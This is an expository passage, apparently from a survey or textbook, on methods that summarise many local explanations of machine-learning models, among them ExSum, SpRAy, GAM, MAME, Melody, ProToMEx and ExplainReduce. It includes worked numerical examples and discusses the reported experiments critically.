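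Zhou and colleagues score a rule on three measures. Let U be a word occurrence drawn at random from a randomly chosen text. Let e(U) be its attribution and b(U) the range the rule predicts for that attribution. Let V be the attribution of another occurrence drawn the same way.

- Coverage = P(the rule applies to U)
- Validity = P(e(U) is in b(U), given that the rule applies to U)
- Sharpness = the average of 1 − P(V is in b(U) and V ≠ e(U)), over occurrences to which the rule applies

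Validity measures how often the rule is right, and sharpness measures how hard it would be for the rule to be right by luck. Coverage here is a share of word occurrences, unlike SP-LIME's feature coverage, which adds up the importance of different words.

The following invented attributions come from three reviews of four words each, so every word has the same chance of being U.

| Review | Attributions |
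|---|---|
| "A superb, moving drama" | a +0.02, superb +0.48, moving +0.31, drama +0.05 |
| "Charming cast, dull script" | charming +0.12, cast +0.03, dull −0.45, script −0.04 |
| "Not a charming film" | not −0.40, a −0.01, charming −0.08, film +0.01 |

Suppose a reader sees only the first review and proposes that strongly positive words have attributions between 0.3 and 1. The rule applies to "superb", "moving" and both uses of "charming", so its coverage is 4/12, or 33%. Only the attributions for "superb" and "moving" fall in the range, so its validity is 2/4, or 50%. Its sharpness is the average of four values, one for each word the rule applies to. The value is 1 − 1/12 for "superb" and for "moving", because one other attribution falls in the range, and 1 − 2/12 for each "charming", because two others do. The average is 87.5%.

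| Where the rule applies | Predicted range | Coverage | Validity | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive words in any review | 0.3 to 1 | 33% | 50% | 87.5% |
| Positive words in any review | −0.1 to 1 | 33% | 100% | 25% |
| Positive words in reviews without "not" | 0.1 to 1 | 25% | 100% | 83% |

Widening the range makes the rule always right but nearly uninformative, because most words of any kind would satisfy it. Restricting the rule to reviews without "not" lowers coverage somewhat but keeps the other two scores high.

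Whoever writes the rules can rank them by priority, so that a word covered by two rules follows the higher-ranked one. A catch-all rule at the bottom brings coverage to 100%.

### Informal conclusions about film reviews

Zhou and colleagues first used these measures to evaluate how people already generalise from a few explanations. They took 1, 10 or 30 explanations of sentences from film reviews, chosen at random or by submodular pick, the selection rule in SP-LIME. They imitated three kinds of reader. The first starts from a belief, for example that words of above-average positivity have above-average attributions. The second takes the middle 90% of the attributions seen for a type of word. The third notes a separate range for every word seen.

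The belief-based rules had low validity overall. With ten explanations, only one rule for a type of word was right more than 80% of the time, and it concerned function words in randomly chosen sentences. Using a separate range for each word gave the best coverage and validity, but 30 explanations produced more than 500 ranges, and similar words had very different ones.

Submodular pick (SP-LIME) showed the reader a wider variety of words, which helped the word-by-word rules cover more text. However, the rules drawn from its selections were generally less valid than those from random sentences, because it under-represents common words. It gives no credit for showing a word twice, but a reader has to see a word several times to learn how much its attribution varies. A selection made for variety is therefore a poor sample to generalise from, and anyone who attaches claims to an ensemble should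 estimate the attribution ranges from other, randomly chosen texts.

The researchers then wrote their own rules using 300 sentences, aiming for 90% validity, and tested them on 1,910 others. An interface showed which words the rules didn't yet cover and adjusted the ranges automatically.

| Rule for | Predicted range | Coverage | Validity | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly negative adjectives | −1 to −0.06 | 3.2% | 91.6% | 83.5% |
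| Other strongly negative words | −1 to −0.01 | 1.2% | 89.9% | 71.4% |
| Strongly positive words | 0.01 to 1 | 5.1% | 91.9% | 40.0% |
| Weakly negative words | −1 to 0.05 | 5.7% | 91.7% | 31.4% |
| Weakly positive words | −0.11 to 1 | 15.4% | 91.2% | 11.3% |
| Function words | −0.07 to 0.12 on average | 47.5% | 90.8% | 23.5% |

Three more rules covered negations, people's names and words with a sentiment score of zero. On the unseen sentences, all nine rules together had a validity of 89.4% and a sharpness of 26.2%. An attribution picked at random from elsewhere in the data would satisfy the rules about 74% of the time, so their validity is only about 15 percentage points above that baseline. The researchers call this "only a crude understanding" of the explanations.

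They also conclude that negative words are stronger evidence for the classifier than positive ones. Zewe (2022), in *Unpacking black-box models*, reports Zhou's suggestion that reviewers may be less blunt when they criticise. The scores support the conclusion less well than they seem to. The ranges for strongly positive words and for strongly negative words other than adjectives are mirror images, yet their sharpness is 40% and 71% respectively. The difference arises entirely because about 60% of all attributions in the data are above 0.01 and only about 29% are below −0.01. The conclusion is safer for negative adjectives, which have a tighter range.

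The positive tilt for function words may come from the explanation method. SHAP masks words to see how the prediction changes, and Zhou and colleagues infer that the classifier reacts negatively to the ungrammatical sentences this creates. If so, the rule has the problem that Rychener and colleagues raised about deleting single words.

### Rules about pairs of questions

The second case study used QQP, a collection of question pairs in which a model must decide whether the two questions mean the same thing. The researchers used LIME to explain a BERT classifier, wrote eleven rules from 500 pairs and tested them on about 40,000 others.

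Two of the rules predict that matching words in the two questions have similar attributions. They apply to nouns, verbs, adjectives and pronouns that have exactly one match in the other question. To reach 90% validity, the rules had to allow a difference of up to 0.07 when the classifier answered "different" and up to 0.18 when it answered "same". Words with no match had attributions between −0.35 and 0.01 in 90% of cases when the answer was "different", so they mostly pushed the classifier towards that answer. The researchers found no useful range for these words when the answer was "same".

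They suggest that the classifier answers "different" by default and needs every part of both questions to agree before it answers "same". This nearly describes two modes, but the rules don't test it. They show only that attributions vary more for one answer than for the other, which could have other causes.

The rule about matching words also doesn't distinguish a model that understands the questions from one that only compares their vocabulary. As the earlier example with placeholders showed, LIME could assign both copies of "doctor" a weight of zero for a classifier that relied purely on word overlap. The two weights would then match, so the rule would hold without exposing the shortcut.

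Together, the eleven rules had a validity of 90.0% and a sharpness of 29.1% on the unseen pairs. For comparison, the researchers automatically gave each word its own range around its average attribution, at the same sharpness. This took more than 2,000 rules, which applied to only 82% of words in the unseen pairs and were right for 84% of those.

### Attaching rules to an ensemble

Zhou and colleagues did not pair individual selected explanations with rules, but their measures would allow it. If an ensemble included the review "A superb drama", whoever built the ensemble could add the claim that strongly positive words have attributions above 0.1 in reviews without negation. Readers would then not have to guess which features of the example are supposed to generalise. Low validity on unseen reviews would show that the example is not typical, low coverage would show that it is an outlier,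 and low sharpness would show that the claim is too vague to be useful.

A rule with good scores may not correspond to a mode, because ExSum's rules group words while a mode groups inputs. A single review can contain words covered by most of the nine rules above. To describe a mode, a rule's condition would have to pick out whole texts, which the definition permits. Even then, one rule for reviews containing "dull" and another for those containing "tedious" could both score well while describing the same behaviour. Rules also predict attributions rather than outputs, so their scores don't measure instance coverage, the share of inputs for which an explanation predicts the model's output within a set error.

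The scores also don't measure whether the attributions are correct. Suppose an explanation method assigned zero to every word of every text. The rule "every attribution is zero" would have 100% coverage and 100% validity. It would also have 100% sharpness, because the formula leaves out values equal to the word's own. Zhou and colleagues mention such a method as easy to understand but completely wrong, so they don't treat understandability as a substitute for correctness. According to *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025), even accurate attributions need not support conclusions about how a model behaves on other inputs without further assumptions about the model.

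More data is less of a problem for this approach than for selecting examples. The QQP rules give a reader eleven claims to read whether the collection contains 500 pairs or 40,000, although someone still has to compute an explanation for every pair tested. More data makes the scores for rare cases more reliable. One QQP rule covers only 0.1% of words, so its validity of 95.7% on the 500 pairs was probably calculated from a few dozen words at most. The study doesn't show whether larger models need more rules, since it tested one RoBERTa and one BERT classifier on different tasks.

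The main drawback is the amount of human work. Each set of rules took about three hours, and whoever wrote them had to know which features to use, such as sentiment scores for reviews and matching words for questions. A missing feature can hide a behaviour. For example, in "They felt like the same movie to me", the word "same" has a sentiment score of only 0.028 but an attribution of −0.82, which no rule based on sentiment alone would predict.

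### Language models that write and test claims

Researchers have since used language models for parts of this work. Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, use a method called GloVE to explain models that label prompts as harmful or harmless. One such model wrongly labelled a question about cutting the heads off fish while cooking as harmful. A second language model proposes reasons for and against the label, such as "cutting off heads" and "culinary context". A verifier, also a language model, keeps only the reasons that fit the words LIME identified as important. GloVE then merges similar reasons from many prompts into general rules and checks that the original reasons imply each rule.

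On seven datasets, GloVE's rules agreed with one judge model's decisions 71% to 98% of the time and with another's 57% to 97% of the time. Some of the highest figures come from datasets made up of harmful prompts, where a rule that always answered "harmful" would probably do well too. On XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous, agreement was 74% and 60%. Removing the check on merged rules reduced agreement from 88% to 5% in one case but raised it from 56% to 73% in another. Eighteen people used either GloVE's rules or those of an older word-based method to predict a judge's decisions on XSTest. They were right 60% of the time with GloVE's rules and 58% with the older method's, which is not a significant difference.

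Other work tests descriptions of a language model's features, which are patterns of internal activity that respond to particular kinds of text. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) have a language model propose a description, write 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 that should not, and revise the description when it fails. One feature's first label was about knowledge of technology and troubleshooting, which generalised from the topic of the examples but missed their language. After testing, the description became informal French in discussions of technology.

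A revised description ranked first for between 64% and 83% of features, depending on which model wrote it. This is weaker evidence of improvement than it appears, because up to four revisions competed with one original. If all five descriptions were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time by chance.

*SAGE* (2025) also has a language model write new sentences from a description and counts how many strongly activate the feature. An ensemble could use this test for modes that are rare in the available collection, since the test doesn't depend on existing examples.

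Some behaviours are hard to notice from examples. Examples that strongly activate a feature, for instance, don't readily reveal what would suppress it. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) extract rules directly from the weights of GPT-2 small, an early language model. In one illustration, a Canadian city followed by "speaks" promotes "English", but "Montreal" suppresses it. However, most features needed around 100 rules for a good description, and features in higher layers generally needed more rules, which still fitted them less well.

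Claims written by language models need testing because they can be persuasive but wrong. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared claims from several sources about how game-playing agents changed during training. Human experts rated the claims from language-model summaries highest, but only 21% of those claims significantly helped a judge tell early behaviour from late behaviour, the lowest share of any source.

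Several claims can also pass a test while describing the same behaviour. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of a model. One language model proposes a difference between the versions from about 20 pairs of responses, and another tries to use that difference to tell which version wrote each of a set of unseen responses. The researchers planted one of 36 personality traits in one version and searched for differences in 35 groups of prompts about other traits, repeating the search four times for each planted trait. On average, 34.6 of the 35 differences proposed in a search passed the test, though all came from one planted change. About 65% described the planted trait, and most of the others described related but vaguer traits.

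To reduce such repetition, Pope and colleagues group claims whose scores rise and fall together across the same responses and keep a few from each group. The same step could group ensemble claims about "dull" and "tedious" if someone scored both on the same reviews and each claim was general enough to apply to reviews containing the other word.

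## SpRAy and related methods: sorting whole explanations into groups

Pope and colleagues group written claims whose scores rise and fall together. Researchers can also group the explanations themselves before anyone writes a claim. They explain every input, group similar explanations and show a reader one example from each group. The size of a group indicates how many inputs its example represents, information that SP-LIME's selection doesn't provide. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method of this kind for images, called Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

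### From relevance maps to groups

SpRAy starts by computing a relevance map for each image, which gives every pixel a relevance score. Lapuschkin and colleagues use layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the model's output backwards through its layers. Each unit divides the relevance it receives among the units that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions. If a unit has a relevance of 0.6 and the two units below it contributed 2 and 1 to its activity, they receive 0.4 and 0.2. The pixel scores therefore add up to the output.

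The second step makes the maps the same size. SpRAy lays a grid of 20 × 20 cells over each map and adds up the relevance in each cell. Each explanation becomes a list of 400 numbers in the same order, so any two can be compared cell by cell. Grids of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 50 × 50 gave similar results.

Next, SpRAy builds a similarity graph by linking each map to its k nearest neighbours, where k is the logarithm of the number of maps (about 7 for 1,000 maps). Let W be a table with a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 for every other pair, and let D be a table with each map's number of links on its diagonal. The method then computes the eigenvalues of

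L = D − W

The eigenvalues of L are the numbers λ for which Lv = λv has a nonzero solution v. The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of completely separate groups in the graph.

Suppose six maps form two separate triangles. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, with one zero for each group. If a single link joins the triangles, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. Only one eigenvalue is now zero, but the jump from 0.44 to 3, called the eigengap, still suggests two groups. A standard clustering algorithm then uses the solutions v to assign each map to a group. Lapuschkin and colleagues use a rescaled version of L so that they can compare sets of different sizes.

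The eigengap is only a rough guide to the number of groups. In a simulation, the researchers drew points from four bell curves whose centres were 2 units apart. With a standard deviation of 0.2, exactly four eigenvalues were zero, and with 0.4 there was still a clear gap after the fourth. With 0.8, the curves overlapped and the gap disappeared, although the points still came from four sources. A model could likewise have several overlapping modes and show no gap.

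### How a classifier recognised horses

The main experiment compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 kinds of object. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that feeds a statistical summary of small image patches to a linear model. The other was a deep neural network. They did almost equally well at finding horses, with average precision of 80% and 82%.

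Their relevance maps were very different. For the Fisher vector classifier, the eigenvalues had gaps after the third and fourth, and SpRAy produced four groups of horse photographs:

- images where the relevance lay on a horse and rider
- images where it lay on hurdles and other signs of a riding competition
- tall images where it lay on a source tag, a line of text naming the website the photograph came from
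- wide images where it lay on the same kind of tag

About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, usually in the bottom left corner. The collection had been a popular benchmark for years without anyone reporting the tags.

Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the shortcut by editing images. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it a horse. These edits are much stronger evidence of a shortcut than the grouping, because they show that the feature shared by a group changes the model's output.

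SpRAy recovered the tag shortcut, which the researchers had already noticed in individual maps, and found another they had missed. The neural network needed square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs by copying the pixels along their edges. For aeroplanes this often produced smooth blue bands at the top and bottom, and SpRAy separated a small group of aeroplane images whose relevance lay on those bands. Other ways of making the images square lowered the network's average aeroplane score, and padding with random noise lowered it most.

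The hurdle group has weaker support. Both classifiers found horses more often in images with hurdles, but only the Fisher vector classifier's maps highlighted the hurdles. The neural network's maps showed relevance on the horse and the rider's knees, and it probably found horses more often in these images because a horse in mid-jump has a distinctive shape. The researchers had removed tags from images but did not report doing the same with hurdles.

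Four groups also do not necessarily mean four modes. The two tag groups seem to show one shortcut, which SpRAy split because the tag falls in a different part of the grid in tall and wide images. The grid can also put different strategies in the same group. The neural network's horse maps formed a single well-connected group, which may mean that it had one way of recognising horses. But its relevance moved with the animal, and a comparison by location might not separate two strategies that both do this. SpRAy's clearest successes were with features that stay in one place, such as tags, borders and the water below boats.

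### Grids, columns and word positions

Pixels correspond by position across photographs, even when the contents differ. For example, the bottom left cell always covers the bottom left of the picture, where a website tends to put its tag. Table columns correspond more closely, since each column has the same meaning in every row.

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that predicts the strength of concrete from its age and ingredients. For one sample with a low predicted strength, the attributions show that too little cement and a below-average age lowered the prediction, while a large amount of blast furnace slag partly offset this. Because "age" means the same thing for every sample, the researchers could add up its attributions over many samples. They sorted the samples into three groups and found that age mostly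 lowered the predicted strength, while the ingredients raised it in one group.

Those three groups came from the concrete data, not from the explanations, so they show how the model treats three kinds of concrete. Two samples with similar recipes could still get their predictions for different reasons. SpRAy groups the attributions instead, so it can separate such samples. Samek and colleagues describe it as a general procedure that explains each input with any local explanation method, normalises the explanations and clusters them.

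Stretching or squeezing every review to the same length may not be enough to make the same procedure work on text. The table gives invented attributions for three reviews that already have the same length.

| Review | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Superb cast, dull plot" | +0.5 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| "Dull plot, superb cast" | −0.4 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 |
| "Spielberg film, badly lit" | +0.5 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |

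The first two reviews get their scores for the same reasons, but their attributions are 1.27 apart when compared position by position. The first and third are at distance zero, although one relies on praise and the other on a director's name. The third word of a review has no fixed role, unlike the bottom left corner of a photograph. Squeezing longer reviews would add another problem, since fitting twelve words into four cells would combine three words in each cell, and a compliment could cancel out a complaint.

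### GAM: comparing rankings of features

GAM, the method of Ibrahim and colleagues, compares explanations by how they rank the features. After converting attributions to absolute percentages, it looks at every pair of features that two explanations put in opposite orders. One of its two distance measures, a weighted form of Kendall's tau, is

distance = Σ w_i × w_j over all pairs i, j in opposite orders

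where w_i is feature i's percentage in one explanation multiplied by its percentage in the other.

Suppose one concrete sample has attributions of 50% for cement, 30% for age and 20% for water. A second has 50% for age, 30% for cement and 20% for water, so cement and age have swapped places. Cement and age each have a w of 0.15, and the distance is 0.0225. If the second sample had 50% for cement, 30% for water and 20% for age, the swap would involve the two less important features and the distance would be 0.0036.

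GAM then groups the explanations with K-medoids, a clustering algorithm that represents each group by its most central member. The result is an ensemble explanation in the strict sense, because each representative is the explanation of a real input. GAM also reports the size of each group. Users can choose the number of groups with the silhouette score, which is high when explanations are close to others in their own group and far from those in the nearest other group.

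Ibrahim and colleagues tested GAM on artificial data where the correct groups were known. Each example had two features, A and B, but only A predicted the label in half of the data and only B in the other half. A small neural network learned the task with 99% accuracy. GAM sorted LIME explanations of 2,000 test examples into a group of 953 that relied 93% on A and a group of 1,047 that relied 95% on B. When A was the useful feature in 75% of cases, the groups contained 72% and 28% of the examples. These sizes are close to the true proportions, but they don't show whether each example was put in the right group.

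The result also depended on which method produced the local explanations, and clustering can't correct a fault that those explanations share. With Integrated Gradients, another attribution method, the two groups contained 610 and 1,390 examples. With a third method, the groups varied greatly with the choice of baseline, the neutral input that the method compares with each example.

The other tests used real tabular data. On mushroom data, GAM found three groups, but about eight of the ten most important features were the same in all three, so the groups may be variations on one mode. On iris data, the three groups matched the three predicted species with one exception, so a reader could have guessed the grouping from the labels. On credit application data, 55 credit modelling practitioners said whether GAM or SP-LIME gave them a more intuitive way to improve a model, and their answers split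 almost equally between GAM, SP-LIME and no preference.

None of the tests used text, and GAM's distance would work badly on a bag of words. Suppose one explanation gives all its weight to "dull" and another to "superb". Each word has a percentage of zero in one of the explanations, so every w is zero and the distance is zero, as it would be for any two explanations with no words in common. The problem is milder with tabular data, but the formula still puts (60%, 40%) and (40%, 60%) further apart than (93%, 7%) and (5%, 95%), although the second pair differs more.

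### MAME: merging explanations into a tree

GAM clusters explanations after another method has produced them. MAME, by Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, fits the explanations and groups them at the same time. It minimises the sum of three costs:

1. the error of each local surrogate, as in LIME
2. a penalty on large weights, which keeps each explanation short
3. β × the total distance between the weights of linked inputs

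When β is zero, the third term vanishes and every input has its own LIME explanation. As β rises, differences between linked explanations are penalised more heavily, and the explanations merge until one covers the whole dataset. Recording the mergers gives a tree with local explanations as its leaves and a global explanation at its root. A reader can cut the tree at any level to get, say, four explanations. These are new explanations fitted to groups, whereas GAM selects existing ones.

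MAME has an advantage over clustering finished explanations because it penalises prediction error, which increases when two explanations that describe the model differently are merged. In tests on four classification datasets, the researchers explained each new input with the explanation of its nearest training example and measured how well this predicted a neural network's output. With only a few groups, MAME predicted the output better than SP-LIME and better than a two-step method that generated LIME explanations and then clustered them. A selection method could also keep the explanations that best predict the model's output.

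The groups depend on the links as well as the costs. For these tests, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues sorted the inputs by the model's output and linked only direct neighbours in the list. MAME merges explanations only along links, so every group is an unbroken stretch of the list, such as all loan applicants with a predicted repayment probability between 60% and 70%. Such a group may include applicants who got similar predictions for different reasons, and leave out others whose predictions share those reasons. Good predictions from these groups are therefore not evidence that each group is a mode.

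The researchers also tested MAME against SP-LIME and the two-step method with thirty data scientists, ten for each method. Each participant saw four group explanations of a loan model and ten applicants. Those using MAME matched an applicant to the most similar group about seven times out of ten. Those using the other methods did so fewer than three times out of ten, which is close to guessing. MAME users also estimated the model's output more accurately, but the display included each group's average output, so anyone who found the right group could use that as an estimate.

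In a case study on 2,500 oil wells, an expert recognised two of MAME's groups as the same type of pump from different manufacturers. The researchers had cut the tree at four groups because there were four prominent types of manufacturer, so this shows that the groups made sense to someone who knew the pumps, but it is weaker evidence about the model. All the datasets were tables except the airline queries, which the researchers converted to 128 columns.

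### Topics as shared columns for text

For text, the columns must be broader than single words but recur more often than sentences. *MELODY* (Chan, Nonato and colleagues, 2020) uses topics, which here are groups of words with similar meanings. Neural networks for text usually start by turning each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for words used in similar ways. *MELODY* clusters these embeddings to get the topics. A topic's score in a document is the highest attribution among the topic's words in that document.

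Using topics as columns fixes one of SP-LIME's errors in the earlier five-review example. If "dull" and "tedious" belong to the same topic, the two explanations based on these words share a column, and a method can identify the second as a repeat. The table also has fewer empty cells, which makes groups easier to find.

Merging words can also hide differences, as it would have with "disappointed" and "unsatisfied" in the experiments by Mor and colleagues. Taking the embeddings from the classifier itself, as Chan and colleagues suggest, may reduce this risk, since training can move words apart if the classification depends on the difference between them. Using the highest attribution as the topic score also loses information, because a review with one boredom word at 0.45 gets the same score as a review with five at 0.45 each. Topics don't help with "unpredictable" if the embeddings come from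 a network's first layer, because the word then has the same embedding in both of its uses.

Melody groups the documents and the topics together. It looks for a rearrangement of the table in which blocks of documents use blocks of topics, and minimises

cost = β_R × (number of document groups) + β_C × (number of topic groups) + information lost

The last term measures how much detail disappears when the blocks replace the original values. Users set the two penalties β_R and β_C, so the number of groups depends partly on how short a summary they want.

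Chan and colleagues tested Melody on photographs of birds, credit applications and text. The text was 22,200 complaints to a US consumer finance agency, which a neural network sorted into ten classes, such as mortgages and credit cards, with 85% accuracy. They made 500 topics, and Melody put the complaints into 28 groups and the topics into 23. They measured running time and information loss, but left it to a later user study to test whether the summaries help people understand a model better.

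### Grouping by subject and grouping by reason

In the main text example, an analyst looks at complaints about consumer loans and finds a group that relies on words such as "auto", "bmw" and "ford". More than 120 loan complaints contained such words, and the network classified 93% of them correctly. The analyst concludes that car purchases are a common topic of complaint.

That conclusion is about customers, but it may also describe the model. The network's task is to identify what a complaint is about, so words about cars are a sensible reason to choose "consumer loan". Grouping by subject and grouping by reason give much the same result for this task, so we can't tell from this example which of the two Melody does.

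They are easier to tell apart in film reviews. The table shows three invented reviews, with the number of words from each topic and the classifier's attribution in brackets.

| Review | War | Comedy | Boredom | Directors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A dull war film set in the trenches" | 2 (0) | 0 | 1 (−0.45) | 0 |
| "Spielberg's war film, set in the trenches" | 2 (0) | 0 | 0 | 1 (+0.40) |
| "A tedious comedy with few jokes" | 0 | 2 (0) | 1 (−0.36) | 0 |

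The first and third reviews belong to the same mode because their attributions are close: the distance between them is 0.09, compared with 0.60 between the first and second. The classifier gives both the first and third lower scores for being boring. Comparing word counts would instead put the first review closer to the second (1.4) than to the third (2.8), because the first two are about war.

Lapuschkin and colleagues found the same contrast in photographs. When they clustered the horse photographs instead of their relevance maps, the groups reflected the colours and layout of the scenes, and the source tags did not stand out. The aeroplane photographs separated into planes in a clear blue sky and planes on the ground. Clustering the network's relevance maps also grouped some of the sky images together, but it did so because of the artificial borders.

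Clustering attributions reduces the influence of a text's subject on the groups but does not remove it, because an explanation can give weight only to words in the text. A reviewer may describe boredom as "endless battles" in a war film and "stale jokes" in a comedy, and a topic model could put those phrases in different topics. The explanations would then look different even if the classifier treated both phrases as signs of boredom. Grouping predictions by how parts of a language model respond to each text would not depend on the words in this way.

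Editing the text can help tell the two apart, much as editing photographs did. A researcher could change "war film" to "comedy" in the first review and keep "dull", then change "dull" to "gripping" and keep "war film". If only the second change affects the output much, the review belongs in a group defined by boredom.

### Learning topics from examples and labels

*ProToMEx* (Georgara, Valoor and Ramchurn, 2026) applies topics in the opposite direction, by turning tables into text. It assumes that a model may make the same decision for different reasons. For example, a lending model might refuse one loan because of low income and high debt, and another because of an unstable work history.

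ProToMEx divides each numerical column into ranges and treats each range as a word, so an applicant becomes a short document. It repeats the words for ranges that are common among applicants with the same predicted label, and adds a word for the label itself. It then runs latent Dirichlet allocation, which finds topics, or sets of words that tend to occur together, and describes each document as a mixture of them. Each topic is a combination of value ranges that often accompanies a label, and an applicant's mixture of topics serves as the local explanation.

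ProToMEx doesn't use attributions. It learns which values occur with which predictions, and the model may ignore some of those values. If most approved and most refused applicants have no previous defaults, that value will be prominent in both groups' documents. On a lung cancer dataset, SHAP identified about ten features as influential for a typical prediction, and ProToMEx left out three or more of them in about 80% of cases. SHAP can also be wrong, but this is a large disagreement about which features the model uses.

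Georgara and colleagues knew which pattern had generated each example in their artificial data. They compared the topics with these patterns on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the results for three datasets with ten features and two labels.

| Patterns in the data | Similarity of topics to patterns | Similarity of an example's most probable topic to its own pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
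| 10 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

The topics matched the patterns less well when there were more patterns. There is little other direct evidence on how well these methods work with more modes. The patterns describe how the researchers made the data, but the neural network may have learned different rules that give the same labels.

Georgara and colleagues tested ProToMEx only on tables. On film reviews, its topics would probably follow the films' subject matter even more closely than Melody's do, because words about war occur together whether or not a classifier uses them. If the classifier gave most reviews of war films high scores, "trenches" and "soldiers" could end up in a topic labelled "positive" even though the classifier had relied only on words of praise.

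### Larger collections

Sorting whole explanations takes computing time on top of the time needed to produce them. GAM compares every pair, so 100,000 explanations would require about 5 billion comparisons. Its tests used at most 2,000 explanations. Chan and colleagues avoid most comparisons by using hashing to quickly find rows that are likely to be similar. This reduced the time to summarise the complaints from more than seven hours to nine seconds on a laptop. ProToMEx took 6 to 118 seconds to learn its topics on four public datasets, and then explained each new example about 19 to 30 times faster than LIME.

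More data can make rare modes easier to detect. SpRAy links every explanation to its k nearest neighbours, so a group can be completely separate only if it has at least k + 1 members. That minimum is eight members (0.8%) in a collection of 1,000 explanations and 13 (0.013%) in a collection of 100,000. A mode that governs one input in a thousand would therefore almost certainly not form a separate group in the smaller collection, but it could in the larger one if its examples resemble each other in the units the method compares.

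## ExplainReduce: keeping the explanations that predict the model best

SpRAy and GAM compare explanations part by part, so they work only when the parts correspond. *EXPLAINREDUCE* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) instead compares what explanations predict. It treats each local explanation as a small surrogate model that also makes predictions for other inputs. If the surrogates for two loan applicants each predict the complex model's output for the other applicant, a reader needs only one of the two surrogates, even if they give weight to different columns.

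The researchers have another reason not to rely on an explanation's contents. In earlier work with SLISEMAP, a method that fits surrogates without creating altered inputs, they noticed that several surrogates fit most inputs about equally well. Two explanations can therefore differ without showing two modes, because both may be acceptable accounts of the same input. Some surrogates also fit many inputs, which suggests that a few could replace the full set.

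Comparing predictions defines a "mode" more exactly as a group of inputs on which one simple model reproduces the complex model's outputs. The complex model can have different reasons for its outputs within one mode. For example, if a film-review classifier only adds up the effects of praise, negations and directors' names, a single weighted sum could reproduce all its outputs. The classifier would then have one mode, even though different words decide different reviews.

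### The loss matrix and three objectives

ExplainReduce starts with a table that has one row per surrogate and one column per input. If f is the complex model, g_i a surrogate and x_j an input, the entry is

L_ij = ℓ(g_i(x_j), f(x_j))

where ℓ measures the error of the surrogate's prediction. The researchers use squared error for numerical outputs and a distance between class probabilities for classification. This loss matrix is cheap to compute once the explanations exist. With 500 surrogates and 100,000 inputs it has 50 million entries, but each takes only a short sum, and the complex model has to run just once per input.

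A selection S covers an input if at least one of its surrogates has an error no greater than a threshold ε. Instance coverage is the share of the n inputs that S covers:

C(S) = (number of inputs j with min_{i in S} L_ij ≤ ε) / n

The user decides how many surrogates to keep and chooses one of three objectives:

- Maximum coverage looks for the selection with the highest C(S).
- Minimum loss looks for the lowest average error when the best selected surrogate predicts each input.
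- The balanced objective maximises λ × C(S) + (1 − λ) × (1 − average error / baseline error), where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of coverage.

The following invented matrix has four surrogates and six inputs. The threshold is 0.10, and bold marks the errors within it.

| Surrogate | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Input 5 | Input 6 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
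| A | **0.08** | **0.08** | **0.08** | **0.08** | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.29 |
| B | **0.01** | **0.01** | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.09** | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.37 |

The greedy algorithm picks one surrogate at a time, as in SP-LIME. For maximum coverage, it starts with A, which covers four inputs, and adds C, the only surrogate that covers a fifth input. For minimum loss, it starts with B, which has the lowest average error. Adding A, C or D would reduce the average to 0.16, 0.13 or 0.08, so it adds D. For the balanced objective, with λ at 0.5 and a baseline error of 0.50, A scores 0.55 and B scores 0.49, so it picks A first. Adding B, C or D would then raise the score to 0.67, 0.72 or 0.74, so it adds D.

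| Objective | Selection | Instance coverage | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum coverage | A and C | 83% | 0.20 |
| Minimum loss | B and D | 33% | 0.08 |
| Balanced | A and D | 67% | 0.09 |

Maximum coverage counts an error of 0.80 on input 6 the same as one of 0.12, so it ranks C above D. Minimum loss penalises four errors just above the threshold only slightly, because they add little to the average.

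In practice, the greedy algorithm does much better on coverage than its guaranteed 63% of the optimum. Seppäläinen and colleagues checked all 75 million ways to choose five surrogates from 100 LIME explanations on each of four datasets. The best selections covered 80% to 87% of the inputs on average, and the greedy ones reached 97% to 99% of that. When the goal was minimum loss, the greedy selection's error was 25% to about 100% higher than the lowest possible. But on unseen inputs, the average gap was at most about 20%.

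### Five surrogates in place of 500

The main experiments used twelve datasets of 2,059 to 266,421 rows. Half of the tasks were to predict a number, such as a car's resale value, and half were to predict a class, such as whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The complex models included random forests, neural networks and a support vector machine. The researchers generated explanations with several methods, including LIME, SHAP and SLISEMAP, and measured how well the selected surrogates predicted each model's outputs on unseen inputs.

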